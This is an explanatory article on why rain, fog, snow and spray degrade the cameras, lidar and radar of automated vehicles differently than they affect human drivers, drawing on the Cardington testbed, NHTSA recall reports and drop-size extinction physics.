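# Why weather poses different risks to automated vehicles than to human drivers

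## How a human and a machine drive through the same rain

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck that can drive itself in at least some places and conditions. It uses cameras, laser pulses and radio waves to sense the road, and software to decide how to drive. In San Francisco and other cities, passengers already ride in such vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Rain, fog, snow and standing water make driving harder for both these vehicles and people, but often for different reasons.

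An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving, at least under stated conditions. *Proof of Concept Study* (Jones, Dudley and colleagues, 2020), a report for the British government by the National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, explains why such a system needs a new kind of safety test. Vehicle approval has long covered the vehicle but not the human who does the seeing and deciding. In an automated vehicle, the seeing and deciding are part of the product. The rain conditions in which a sensor fails may also differ from those in which a person cannot see, so testers cannot simply use the thresholds that suit people.

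### A heavy shower

Early on 20 October 2022 a downpour crossed a test site at Cardington in England, where radar, lidar and cameras faced fixed targets up to 250 m away. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak rain rate as 112 mm/h. Rain rate is the depth of water that falls per hour, here averaged over one minute, so a little under 2 mm fell in the peak minute. That is about as heavy as rain gets in Britain. Over the whole trial, which ran for more than two years, the site had 1,428 mm of rain in 1,062 hours of rainfall, an average of about 1.3 mm/h.

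If rain falls at 60 mm/h for ten minutes and then stops for fifty, the average over the hour is 10 mm/h, but a car on the road during those ten minutes drives through rain at 60 mm/h. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that a shower can be safely within a limit "on average" and still contain short, local bursts far above it.

Rain rate also doesn't measure the size of the drops. The same rate can come from many small drops or fewer large ones. The drop size distribution captures this difference by giving the number of drops of each diameter in a cubic metre of air. Few drivers think about drop size, but it matters for sensors because laser light and radio waves respond differently to drops of different sizes. Two showers with the same rain rate can therefore affect the same sensor quite differently.

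Suppose a person and an automated driving system are each driving a car down a city street at 50 km/h when they run into a shower like the one at Cardington.

### The person

A human driver looks through a large windscreen, and the wipers clear the part needed to see the road. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 103* (2026), a proposal by the US road safety regulator to update its defrosting and wiping standards, describes the rules for this. The wiping standard divides the windscreen into areas, using angles from where the driver's eyes should be, and sets the share of each area that the wipers must clear. A drop that lands between strokes covers a small patch of the view, and the driver looks past it.

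Human drivers also notice when they can't see well. When rain hides the lane markings and blurs the lights ahead, they slow down, though often not enough, and rain does contribute to crashes involving human drivers. But they seldom mistake poor visibility for an empty road.

Much of the knowledge a human driver uses in the rain comes from outside driving, so no instructor has to teach it. People who have stepped into a puddle that was deeper than they expected have some idea that brown water in an underpass may also be deeper than it looks. If they have ever run home without an umbrella, they can guess that a pedestrian with a coat over their head may not look before crossing.

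### The machine

An automated driving system drives in three steps. Sensing collects signals from the surroundings. Perception software turns those signals into a description of the road, the objects on it and the free space between them. Developers train this software on large collections of recorded examples. Planning uses the description to choose a speed and a path, or to stop. Rain can cause an error at any step, and an early error carries through to later steps unless a check catches it.

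Automated vehicles sense their surroundings mainly with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records light, much as an eye does, and supplies the colour and texture that software needs to recognise lane markings, signs and pedestrians. Lidar sends out laser pulses, usually at a wavelength near 905 nanometres, just beyond visible red, and times their return. A pulse that returns after a third of a microsecond has reflected off something 50 m away. Automotive radar uses radio waves, usually near 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and measures speed as well as distance.

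Viktor and Kiss (2026), in *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, compared 40 primary studies of sensors and concluded that no single type gives reliable perception in all conditions. Rain and fog weaken lidar signals and obscure camera images. Bad weather affects radar least, but radar shows shapes in less detail. Most developers therefore combine data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings, which is called sensor fusion.

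Rain affects these sensors in several places. Jones and colleagues list them in order from the car ahead back to the sensor: a film of water coats the car ahead, its wheels throw up spray, drops fall between the two cars, and another film forms on the sensor itself. Drops in the air weaken the signal (attenuation) and reflect some of it back toward the sensor (backscatter).

Backscatter can give lidar a false measurement. A return after 33 nanoseconds means something is 5 m ahead, whether it is a bumper or a raindrop. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), a method for detecting objects in lidar data while filtering out weather noise, relies on a simulation that treats each pulse as a bundle of rays. If a single drop accounts for a large enough share of the rays that hit rain, the simulation moves the recorded point to the drop's position. The data then contain a point where there is no object, and may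 lack one where there is. One stray point probably does no harm, but a cluster just ahead of the car could lead the perception system to report an obstacle.

Water on a sensor can affect the image more than the intensity of the rain does. Later on the day of the Cardington downpour, rain lighter than 7 mm/h left drops on the window in front of the camera, and Smith and colleagues found that the image was at times less sharp than it had been in the much heavier rain. Developers can fit sensors with heaters, water-repellent coatings or small wipers. NHTSA proposes to drop the two windscreen standards for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because both were written for a person who needs to see through the glass. The agency adds that failing to monitor the sensors and clear obstructions from them could count as a safety defect.

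An automated vehicle can also mistake poor visibility for an empty road. Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range drops from 100 m to 20 m in heavy rain. If the perception system does not detect the loss, it may treat everything beyond 20 m as clear road. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 m in about a second and a half. The system therefore needs to continuously estimate how far each sensor can see, as well as track what the sensors have found.

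The software's confidence is a poor substitute for such an estimate. *GSRAIN* (2026) added computer-generated rain to three-dimensional reconstructions of street scenes and ran object detectors on the result. In some scenes confidence fell as the rain grew heavier, as it should. But one detector, YOLOv10n, labelled a nearby truck as a car, and its confidence in the wrong label rose with the rain. The error was mild, since a truck mistaken for a car is still an obstacle, and the rain was synthetic, but a safeguard that waits for confidence to drop in bad weather would have missed it.

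Planning can fail even when perception works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The system detected water that might be impassable, but the car slowed down and drove into it anyway. People drive into floodwater too, but each driver makes that decision separately, whereas Waymo reported the same defect in all 3,791 driving systems it later recalled.

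### Who takes over, and when

The consequences of a failure depend on whether a person can take over. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At the lower levels, driver assistance may steer, brake and hold a lane, but the person remains responsible for most of the driving and has to step in when the system reaches its limits. At levels 4 and 5, the system must operate without human help, and the vehicle can run driverless.

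Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It mentions glare and airborne obscurants but does not single out rain. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. A driver can make up for a blinded camera only if warned early enough to look up, understand the scene and brake. When NHTSA moved the case to a fuller engineering analysis in March 2026, it had not yet decided whether there was a defect.

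A driverless vehicle has no driver to warn when it cannot safely go on, so it has to bring itself to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Stopping can also cause problems. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco in November 2026 and caused traffic jams, and that the company suspended its service in the city.

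It is better to keep the vehicle out of such conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, including weather, that the developer designed the system for. The current operational domain is the conditions the vehicle is actually in. The system should drive only while those conditions are within the ODD, and someone or something has to check that they are.

Waymo has done part of this checking from outside the car. After the April flood, it narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. On 23 November, days after the traffic jams, it stopped all rides in the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) also reports that the city advised human drivers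 to avoid nonessential travel. Residents could weigh that advice for each trip, whereas Waymo made a single decision for its whole fleet.

### Four groups of weather risk

The table sorts the risks by how they compare for the two drivers, with one example of each.

| Group | Example | The person | The automated driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both | Slippery road | Tyres lose grip and braking takes longer | The same |
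| Worse for the machine | Drops on a lens | Wipers clear a large windscreen, and the eye looks past single drops | A few drops can blur much of the image, even in light rain |
| Better for the machine | Fog | The driver has only eyesight to go on | Radar can detect objects that fog hides from the eye |
| Only for the machine | Laser return from a raindrop | No counterpart | Perception may report an object that does not exist |

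Weather risks depend on the vehicle's sensors. A car with only cameras lacks radar's advantage in fog, and even with radar that advantage has limits. Radar waves pass through fog easily because the droplets are far smaller than the wavelength, yet during one foggy morning at Cardington the radar signal grew steadily weaker. Smith and colleagues attributed this to moisture building up on the sensor and the targets.

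### One passed test

Anyone assessing an automated vehicle must decide what its developer has to show before the vehicle is called safe in rain. A test is the obvious thing to ask for. For example, the car might drive through a rain facility, a hall or track where nozzles make artificial rain, with the controls set to 50 mm/h, and stop in good time for a dummy pedestrian.

This result is useful, but it covers only one car, one target and one kind of rain. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the rate set on the controls does not fully determine the rain produced. The measured rate can differ from the setting, the drops can differ from natural ones in size and speed, and the rain can vary across the test area. A car that stops for the dummy might still fail in a natural shower with the same rain rate but larger drops, or in drizzle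 after an hour of spray has settled on its cameras. The test also does not show how the planner responds to a flooded underpass or, because the rain setting is fixed, whether the system would detect that the rain had exceeded its limit.

A developer who knows the test in advance can also design a car for the test rather than for the road. Jones and colleagues expect approval to rest instead on many separate pieces of evidence from a large and varied set of driving situations, partly because that would make such tailoring harder.

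## How rain, fog and snow degrade each sensor

Rain affects sensing through water in the air, on the sensor's window or cover, on the target and in the spray from other vehicles. The air clears soon after the rain stops, but windows and roads stay wet for longer.

*From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of sensor designs for automated vehicles, describes the claim that a sensor "works in rain" as incomplete unless it specifies the size of the drops, the wind and temperature, the distance and material of the target, and whether the sensor has a heater or a cleaning system.

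### In the air

Light from a target passes through the rain once to reach a camera, while a lidar or radar signal passes through it twice, out and back. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) classifies cameras as passive sensors and lidar and radar as active ones.

Meteorologists describe the clarity of the air by its meteorological optical range, roughly what most people call visibility. It is the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. If this range is 50 m, 5% of the light from a lamp 50 m away comes straight through to a driver's eye or a camera. A laser pulse has to travel to a target at that distance and back, so only 5% of 5% of its light remains, or one part in 400.

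Lidar does better than this comparison suggests, because the laser is bright and the receiver ignores most other light, but it still does badly. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites tests in which lidar returned no points from beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m. In other tests, rain at 45 mm/h cut the distance at which lidar could recognise objects by about 30% and the number of usable points by 45%.

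Water drops scatter much of the light they remove from a beam. A camera in fog receives less light from the car ahead and more stray light from the fog itself, so the car fades into a grey background. Human drivers have the same problem, and at night their own headlights make it worse. Lidar records false points when drops scatter its light straight back to the sensor.

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, measured these effects in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. A white SUV drove towards fixed sensors through artificial rain, or through fog with a visibility of about 8 m. The nearest thing the lidar detected was usually the ground some way ahead in dry air, but droplets very close to the sensor in rain and fog. The dense fog also produced a ring of false points around the sensor.

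Fog droplets, usually less than a twentieth of a millimetre across, are too small to scatter much of a radar wave, although they absorb some of its energy. Raindrops can be several millimetres wide and scatter radar waves much more strongly.

The radar in Ingolstadt detected the SUV in all the conditions, including the fog. It also detected the rain itself, out to about 5 m at 16 mm/h and about 11 m at 98 mm/h. Software can use speed to separate the drops from real objects, but a car slowing down close to the sensor can enter the same speed range as the rain.

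### On the window

A raindrop 4 mm wide on a windscreen 70 cm from the driver's eyes covers about a third of a degree of the view. The same drop on a window 2 cm in front of a camera lens covers about 11 degrees. The camera at Cardington had a view only 20 degrees wide. A drop hides some of the image and also distorts part of it by bending the light passing through.

Many cars have their main camera high up behind the windscreen, where the wipers can clear its view along with the driver's. Side and rear cameras and roof-mounted lidars have no wipers unless the manufacturer adds them. A lidar pulse also passes through the sensor's wet window twice, on its way out and back, and the drops there can scatter part of it each time.

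Radar usually sits behind a plastic cover, called a radome, which may be part of the bumper. People don't look through this cover, so a film of water on it is easy to overlook. In *The Influence of the Water-covered Dielectric Radome on 77GHz Automotive Radar Signals*, Yarovoy (2017) found that even a thin film causes considerable signal loss because the water reflects and weakens the wave. Ehrnsperger (2019) modelled layers of water, snow and ice in front of a radar, and measurements at 24 and 77 gigahertz agreed with the model. Engineers can therefore estimate the loss in advance if they know how thick the layer will be.

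Engineers measure such losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the signal, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth. *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a radar equation in which maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of transmitted power. A film that weakened the signal by 20 dB in total would therefore cut the range to about a third.

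Even for a radar with a range of 250 m, that can be a problem, because some objects reflect much less than others. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, a pedestrian's echo is typically 17 or 18 dB weaker than a large vehicle's. A film that weakened echoes by 20 dB would make a truck's echo weaker than a pedestrian's is at the same distance in dry weather.

### On the target

A dry road is rough enough to scatter laser light in all directions, including back to the lidar. A puddle acts more like a mirror and reflects most of the light away from the car. In the Ingolstadt hall, Sezgin and colleagues counted about 14,000 lidar points on the ground in dry conditions and about 8,000 in rain. The count fell to about 2,000 in fog, but the main cause there was probably droplets near the sensor, which kept the beams from reaching the ground.

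Drivers see a similar effect on wet roads at night. The water reflects their headlight beams forward, so the asphalt looks black and the lane markings fade. Cameras have the same difficulty, and wipers don't help.

Water on a target can weaken its radar echo too. This effect is hard to measure outdoors because rain usually wets both the target and the radar's cover.

### In the spray

A car behind a truck on a wet motorway may be in far more water than the rain rate suggests, because of the truck's spray. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) models this spray for CARLA, a driving simulator. Tyres throw up water in four ways, but the vehicle's underside and mudguards quickly stop the drops from two of them. The spray that reaches other vehicles comes mainly from water that the tread grooves carry round and fling off behind, and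 from the wave that the tyre pushes out to the side.

The volume of water that the grooves throw up each second is

*K* × *b* × *v* × *h*

where *b* is the width of the tyre, *K* is the share of that width taken up by grooves, *v* is the speed and *h* is the depth of water in the grooves. Take a tyre 20 cm wide, with a quarter of its width in grooves that hold 2 mm of water. At 100 km/h it throws up nearly 3 litres a second.

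Doubling the speed doubles this amount, but doubling the rain rate makes the water on the road only about 50% deeper, according to the formula that Yang and colleagues use. Once the grooves are full, extra water adds to the side wave instead. Spray can continue after the rain stops because it depends on the water lying on the road.

Most spray droplets are between 0.2 and 6 mm wide, with an average of about 1 mm, and lidar readily detects them. Yang and colleagues found in recordings from Waymo's cars that uneven roads broke the spray behind fast vehicles into separate clouds. Perception software may mistake such a cloud for an obstacle. A truck's spray can hide the road from drivers for a second or two, but they know that it is spray and that the truck is still there. Radar waves pass through spray more easily than light does, though the spray also wets the radar's cover.

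### Driving into the rain

In windless rain, a parked car's roof gets wet while an upright surface at the front stays nearly dry. Once the car moves, that surface hits drops that would otherwise land on the road ahead. Carvalho and Hangan (2023), in *Modelling Weather Precipitation Intensity on Surfaces in Motion*, calculate how much water a flat surface meets each second. They multiply the mass of water in a cubic metre of air by the surface's area and by the drops' approach speed, counting only motion at right angles to the surface.

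A horizontal surface therefore meets drops at the speed they fall, however fast the car goes, while a vertical one meets them at the speed of the car if there is no wind. By the paper's formula, a drop 2 mm wide falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so a vertical sensor window would catch about twice as much of this rain as a horizontal one at 50 km/h, and more than four times as much at 100 km/h.

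Carvalho and Hangan also ran simulations with recorded wind. Below about 40 km/h, a vertical surface received less rain than one sloping at 45 degrees. At higher speeds it received more, and at 120 km/h the difference was 20%. Surfaces that faced backwards or towards the ground received the least, which suggests they are good places for a sensor if it can still cover the road from there.

The researchers tested the model on a track in Ontario, using a car that was first stationary and then driven at up to 80 km/h. The model's results closely matched the measurements, especially in rain. But the instrument on the car was horizontal, so the test confirmed the model only for horizontal surfaces, where speed makes no difference. The model also leaves out the air flowing around the car, which can carry drops past a surface. Human drivers also get more rain on the windscreen at speed, and they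 turn up the wipers.

### The testbed at Cardington

Most of these effects are easier to study one at a time, in a hall or a computer model. The National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office built the testbed at Cardington to measure them together in natural weather. It ran day and night from January 2022 to March 2024, apart from breakdowns and servicing. The site had 1,062 hours of rain on 495 days, and 206 hours of fog or mist with visibility below 1 km on 102 days.

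The sensors stood at one end of a field, and each type had targets made for it. The radar targets were mostly metal corner reflectors, which send waves straight back to their source, and the lidar targets were highly reflective. The cameras had a chart with a sharp, slanted edge between dark and light. Smith and colleagues report results for one device of each type: a radar operating at 76 to 77 gigahertz, a lidar operating at 903 nanometres and a 5.4-megapixel camera.

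Two more instruments measured how much light and how much of a 77 gigahertz signal passed through the air across the field. These measurements were meant to help separate losses in the air from losses at wet windows and targets.

Five disdrometers, which count raindrops by size and fall speed, stood 125 m apart. One disdrometer catches few large drops in a minute, and heavy rain varies even across a field. To estimate the resulting uncertainty, Smith and colleagues generated 200 plausible versions of each disdrometer's data for every minute and pooled the resulting 1,000 rain rates. On the day of the heavy downpour, the uncertainty in the rain rate reached about 20 mm/h. They doubt that more disdrometers would have reduced it much.

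As a baseline, the team also measured how much the readings varied on overcast, dry days. A typical radar echo varied by about 1 dB. Lidar reflectivity, the strength of the echo from a target, varied by about 2% for a target 37 m away and 9% for one 49 m away.

### The rain of 20 October 2022

When the rain peaked at 112 mm/h, with some hail in it, the radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 dB and the target almost disappeared. Over the whole day, the echo at that distance weakened by about 0.16 dB for each extra 1 mm/h of rain, so rain of 50 mm/h would weaken it by about 8 dB. This linear estimate fitted the data less well in the heaviest rain, where an error would matter most.

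Smith and colleagues also predicted the radar's losses from the drop sizes that the disdrometers measured. The prediction was good, but it was too low at the peak, towards the end of the downpour and throughout the lighter rain that followed. This was probably because the calculation left out the hail and the water on the radar and its target.

Lidar reflectivity fell during the downpour and then recovered, as one would expect, but the number of points on the target rose. Smith and colleagues think water on the target may have scattered the light, producing more but weaker points. Judged by the number of points alone, the lidar would have seemed to work better in the downpour. In the lighter rain later, reflectivity was not strongly related to the rain rate.

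The camera's images of the chart became less sharp as the first rain grew heavier. However, this downpour came around sunrise, and in its heaviest part the low light obscured the chart more than the rain did. In the light rain later that day, the images stayed equally sharp for about half an hour, until drops formed on the window of the camera's housing. The sharpness readings then swung widely and at times fell below those from the downpour.

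The effect on the camera was probably larger than these figures show, because the team left out the worst images, in which drops hid the chart or there was too little contrast to measure.

All three sensors took time to recover after the rain stopped, probably because water was still drying on the windows and targets. The recovery time differed between sensors. During this period, a weather report of "no rain" would have been correct but a poor guide to the state of the sensors.

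### Fog at Cardington

Only a few of the fogs occurred in enough daylight with all the needed sensors working. Smith and colleagues chose the morning of 18 March 2022 for the radar and the morning of 26 August for the lidar and camera.

On 18 March, visibility was low by about 3 am and stayed low until the fog ended at around 8:30. The radar signal grew steadily weaker that morning, apparently because of moisture on the sensor and the targets. The amount of water in the air explained only part of the loss. When the fog lifted, the echoes from targets at 71 and 225 m recovered, but the echo from the target at 175 m did not. The same radar measured all three, so the remaining loss probably came from that target and not from the radar's cover.

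On 26 August, visibility fell to 49 m soon after 5 am. Lidar reflectivity rose as the fog thinned, until visibility reached about 750 m, and then levelled off. The number of points was again highest in the thickest fog. A power cut had stopped two of the three visibility meters, so the patchiness of the fog at that stage is unknown. The camera's images grew slightly sharper as the fog cleared, but then the changing daylight overexposed the white parts of the chart and the readings became unstable.

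### What the testbed leaves out

The sensors at Cardington were stationary and met no spray or mud from traffic. Their upright windows caught less rain than those of a moving car would. The ground was grass, which reflects signals differently from tarmac. A car on a wet road would probably lose more signal than these sensors did, although airflow at speed can help push drops off a window.

Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, drove a Hyundai Tucson with a lidar on its roof along a straight test road more than 1 km long in South Korea. But the rain was artificial, with a maximum of 50 mm/h, and the fog was made from glycerin. It is difficult to combine a moving car, natural weather and good measurements of the weather in one test.

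The published results also cover only one rainy day and two foggy mornings, a small part of what the testbed recorded. Another lidar or another shower might have given different results. The team has put more data online and plans a statistical analysis of many more events, though the site had very little snow or extreme fog.

The targets were easier to detect than many things on a road. The lidar's stated range of 220 m applies to an object that reflects 10% of the light that hits it, and the testbed's lidar targets reflected much more than that. The lidar could miss a pedestrian in a dark coat in rain where it still clearly detects such a target.

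No object-recognition software was run on the data either. A radar echo that loses 20 dB or an image that loses half its sharpness is a warning, but an assessor cannot tell from that alone whether the vehicle would have missed a pedestrian.

### Snow and ice

Unlike rain, snow can pile up where it lands. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of sensor failures, therefore lists snow in the air separately from snow and ice on a lens or radar cover. Falling snow scatters light and shortens the range of cameras and lidar. A layer of snow or ice on a radar's cover can detune its antenna.

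*On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (Courcelle, Baril and colleagues, 2022) defines a lidar's visibility in snow as the distance at which half its beams still get past the flakes. This was about 40 m in a calm snowfall and 5 m in a gust during a heavier storm. A lidar beam widens as it travels, so in the paper's formula the snow has to be four times as dense to halve the visibility. By that formula, the snow in the gust was about 64 times as dense as in the calm snowfall.

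Traffic can have a similar effect. On a rural road in Canada, a passing truck lifted enough powder snow to block much of a car's lidar view. The car's software was using lidar to estimate the car's motion, and its error at times rose above 10%, whereas it had stayed below 3% in steady heavy snow among buildings. A human driver in the same cloud would have seen no better, even with wipers.

The laser's wavelength may also matter. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* (2026) compares two lidars in heavy natural snow, which appears to have degraded the 1550-nanometre lidar more than the 905-nanometre one. Water absorbs more light at the longer wavelength, so the result is plausible, but the recording lasted only 30 seconds.

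Snow on a lidar's window can block its view completely. For *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026), researchers in Ontario put a 905 nanometre lidar behind a clear plastic plate and aimed a snow gun at it. As snow built up on the plate, the lidar detected less of the target area until its view was fully blocked. Doubling the flow of water to the gun made visibility fall about 38% faster. The lidar lost its view sooner behind plates tilted at 28 or 40 degrees, roughly like a windscreen, than behind one at 0 degrees. This result depends partly on the path of the snow from the gun, so it may not hold for snow that falls straight down.

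Dry snow blocked the lidar faster than wet snow did, although a smaller share of it stuck. Between 70 and 82% of the dry snow that reached the plate stayed there, compared with 88 to 96% of the wet snow. The researchers attribute the faster blockage to the dry snow's larger, less dense particles, which obscured more of the view.

Mohammadian, Sarayloo and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of Snow Accretion on Camera Lenses of Autonomous Vehicles*, were more concerned about wet snow. They found that snow is especially sticky when about 28% of it is liquid water, and that it then causes a significant loss of visibility, particularly in strong wind. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the "wet" snow in Ontario came from a chamber set to −5 °C, while naturally wet snow forms close to the melting point. In some runs, the chamber's temperature drifted between −8 and −2 °C. A cleaning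 system that passes a test in one kind of snow may still fail in the other.

Snow's effect on lidar is hard to quantify. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* (Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues, 2022) reports outdoor counts of how often lidars detected snow in the air. The counts differed greatly from day to day, and the typical count was sometimes lower in heavier snow. One possible reason is that snow built up on a sensor and weakened its signal. Another is that the same snowfall intensity can come from many small flakes or fewer large ones.

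Ice on an object weakens its radar echo more for some materials than for others. TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for radar* (2025) describes a test in which engineers sprayed water on several objects in a cold chamber and let it freeze in layers. The ice clearly weakened the echoes from a plant, a sheet of glass and a plastic traffic cone, but about 3 mm of ice on a corner reflector made almost no difference. Corner reflectors are therefore steady targets in icy conditions, but tests that use them can miss how ice affects ordinary objects.

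TechWorks' *Evaluating the impact of temperature and ice accumulation for lidar* (2026) reports equally uneven results for lidar. As the ice grew, echoes from a road sign, the plant and the glass weakened, while the echo from the metal reflector strengthened. The number of lidar points on the sign hardly changed, so it remained easy to detect.

Snow on a vehicle can help lidar detect it. *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds with Snow* (2026) describes early tests on two winter driving datasets in which software detected vehicles more accurately in heavier snowfall, because the lidar recorded more points on them. Snow probably reflects laser light better than dark paint or glass does.

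*Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) cites a study in which heavy snow cut vehicle detection by up to 50%, but the study pooled data from different lidars, so part of the drop may come from differences between them. The paper also points out that most simulations model only the snow in the air and leave out the snow lying on cars and roads.

Drivers can clear snow from the windscreen with wipers, heating or a scraper. When snow hides the lane markings, they can follow the tracks of the car in front. An automated vehicle can do this only if its developers have prepared its software for roads without visible markings.

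### Where radar's advantage ends

Radar keeps working in darkness and in fog that cuts a driver's visibility to 8 m. In moderate rain it loses some signal but can still detect a car. It's the best of the three sensors for detecting large objects ahead in bad weather.

Radar's advantage shrinks in very heavy rain, as the 20 dB loss at Cardington shows, and a wet or icy cover can reduce it in any weather. Radar is also not better at every task. Courcelle and colleagues cite work in which lidar did better than radar at working out a vehicle's position in snowstorms.

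Radar also lacks detail, whatever the weather. It cannot detect the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Conventional car radar does not measure height, so it can mistake a bridge overhead for an object on the road. Zhou and colleagues expect newer designs to solve this, with a resolution of about one degree both horizontally and vertically. At 100 m, one degree spans about 1.75 m, so the radar may still merge a pedestrian with the parked car beside them.

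## Why the same rain rate can affect a sensor differently

How much signal a lidar or radar loses in the air depends on the number and size of the drops along its beam, and the rain rate alone does not determine either.

### One raindrop

A raindrop in a beam of light or radio waves absorbs some of the energy and scatters some of it in other directions. The combined effect is called extinction. In 1908 the physicist Gustav Mie published a theory that gives the exact extinction for a sphere, based on its material and its size relative to the wavelength.

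The size parameter measures a raindrop's size relative to a sensor's wavelength. It is the drop's circumference divided by the wavelength. A drop 1 mm wide has a size parameter of about 3,500 for a 905 nm lidar and 0.8 for a 77 gigahertz radar.

Mie's theory also gives the drop's extinction efficiency, which is the energy the drop removes from the beam divided by the energy that would fall on a flat disc of the same width. The efficiency can be greater than 1 because a drop also disturbs waves that pass close to its edge. For a drop much larger than the wavelength, the efficiency is close to 2. Half of that comes from light that hits the drop, and half from light that diffracts, or bends slightly, as it passes the edge. All raindrops are much larger than a lidar's wavelength, so their efficiency is about 2.

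How efficiently a raindrop removes energy from a radar signal depends heavily on the drop's size. At 77 GHz and 10 °C, Mie theory gives an efficiency of about 0.5 for a 0.5 mm drop, 2.7 for a 1 mm drop and 2.8 for a 3 mm drop. Jones and colleagues point out that drops can become very efficient when their size is comparable to the wavelength, and that a small change in size then makes a large difference.

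### From one drop to a shower

The extinction coefficient, *k*, describes how quickly rain weakens a beam. If *k* is 10 per kilometre, the beam loses about 1% of its remaining energy in each metre. Raindrops are far enough apart that one can find *k* by adding up the effects of the single drops in a cubic metre of air:

*k* = (π/4) ∫ *Q*(*D*) *D*² *N*(*D*) d*D*

Here *D* is the diameter of a drop, *Q* is its extinction efficiency and *N*(*D*) is the drop size distribution. The rain rate, *R*, is a similar sum, but it adds up the volume of each drop multiplied by its fall speed, *v*:

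*R* = (π/6) ∫ *v*(*D*) *D*³ *N*(*D*) d*D*

Larger drops fall faster, at a speed roughly proportional to their diameter *D* to the power 0.67. A drop's contribution to the rain rate is therefore proportional to *D* to the power 3.67, while its contribution to lidar extinction is proportional to *D*². A drop twice as wide adds about 13 times as much to the rain rate but removes only four times as much laser light.

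Meteorologists have a similar problem with weather radar, which estimates rain rate from the strength of the echo. At the long wavelengths it uses, a drop's echo is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter, so a few large drops can produce most of the signal. Illingworth and Bouniol say such estimates are accurate to within a factor of about two, largely because the drop sizes are unknown.

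### Two showers at 50 mm/h

Imagine two showers, both with a rain rate of 50 mm/h. In one, every drop is 1 mm wide and falls at 4.0 metres per second. In the other, every drop is 3 mm wide and falls at 8.1 metres per second.

If all the drops are the same size, the two sums simplify. With *n* drops in each cubic metre, the rain rate is *n* × (π/6)*D*³ × *v*. With an efficiency of 2, the extinction coefficient is *n* × (π/2)*D*². Dividing the second by the first removes *n* and leaves

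*k* = 3*R* / (*Dv*)

The shower of 1 mm drops has about 6,600 drops per cubic metre and a lidar extinction coefficient of about 10.4 per kilometre. The shower of 3 mm drops has about 120 drops per cubic metre and a coefficient of about 1.7 per kilometre. Each 3 mm drop blocks nine times as much light as a 1 mm drop, but there are 55 times as many 1 mm drops.

A pulse travels 200 m to reach a target 100 m away and return. Over that distance, it loses about 9 dB in the small drops, which leaves about an eighth of the light, and about 1.5 dB in the large drops, which leaves about 70%.

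Much lighter rain can be worse for lidar if its drops are smaller. By the same formula, half-millimetre drops at 5 mm/h have a coefficient of about 4 per kilometre, more than twice that of the 3 mm drops at 50 mm/h. A rule that allowed a vehicle to drive only in rain below 10 mm/h would therefore permit the shower that is worse for lidar and exclude the other.

Something similar may have happened in tests at a French rain facility, cited by Xia and colleagues. The number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the sizes of the drops and where they fell. Larger drops could explain it, but so could less rain falling through the beam.

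### Light that stays in the beam

The losses of 9 and 1.5 dB are too high because the formula treats all scattered light as lost, although much of it continues almost straight ahead.

Course notes from Colorado State University explain why larger particles send a greater share of their scattered light forward. The notes treat a particle as a collection of tiny sources, each of which sends out its own wave. Straight ahead, these waves are always in step and add up, however far apart the sources are. In other directions, they partly cancel. A larger particle has more sources, which makes the difference between forward and other directions greater.

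With a 905 nm laser, most of the light diffracted by a raindrop stays within about 0.06 degrees of its original direction for a 1 mm drop and about 0.02 degrees for a 3 mm drop. A lidar beam typically spreads by 0.1 degrees or more, so much of this light still reaches the target, and some of the light diffracted on the way back still enters the receiver.

If the lidar collected all the diffracted light, the effective efficiency would be 1 instead of 2, and the losses in the two showers would be about 4.5 and 0.75 dB. The real losses probably lie between these figures and the original ones. The loss in decibels would still be about six times as large in the shower of small drops.

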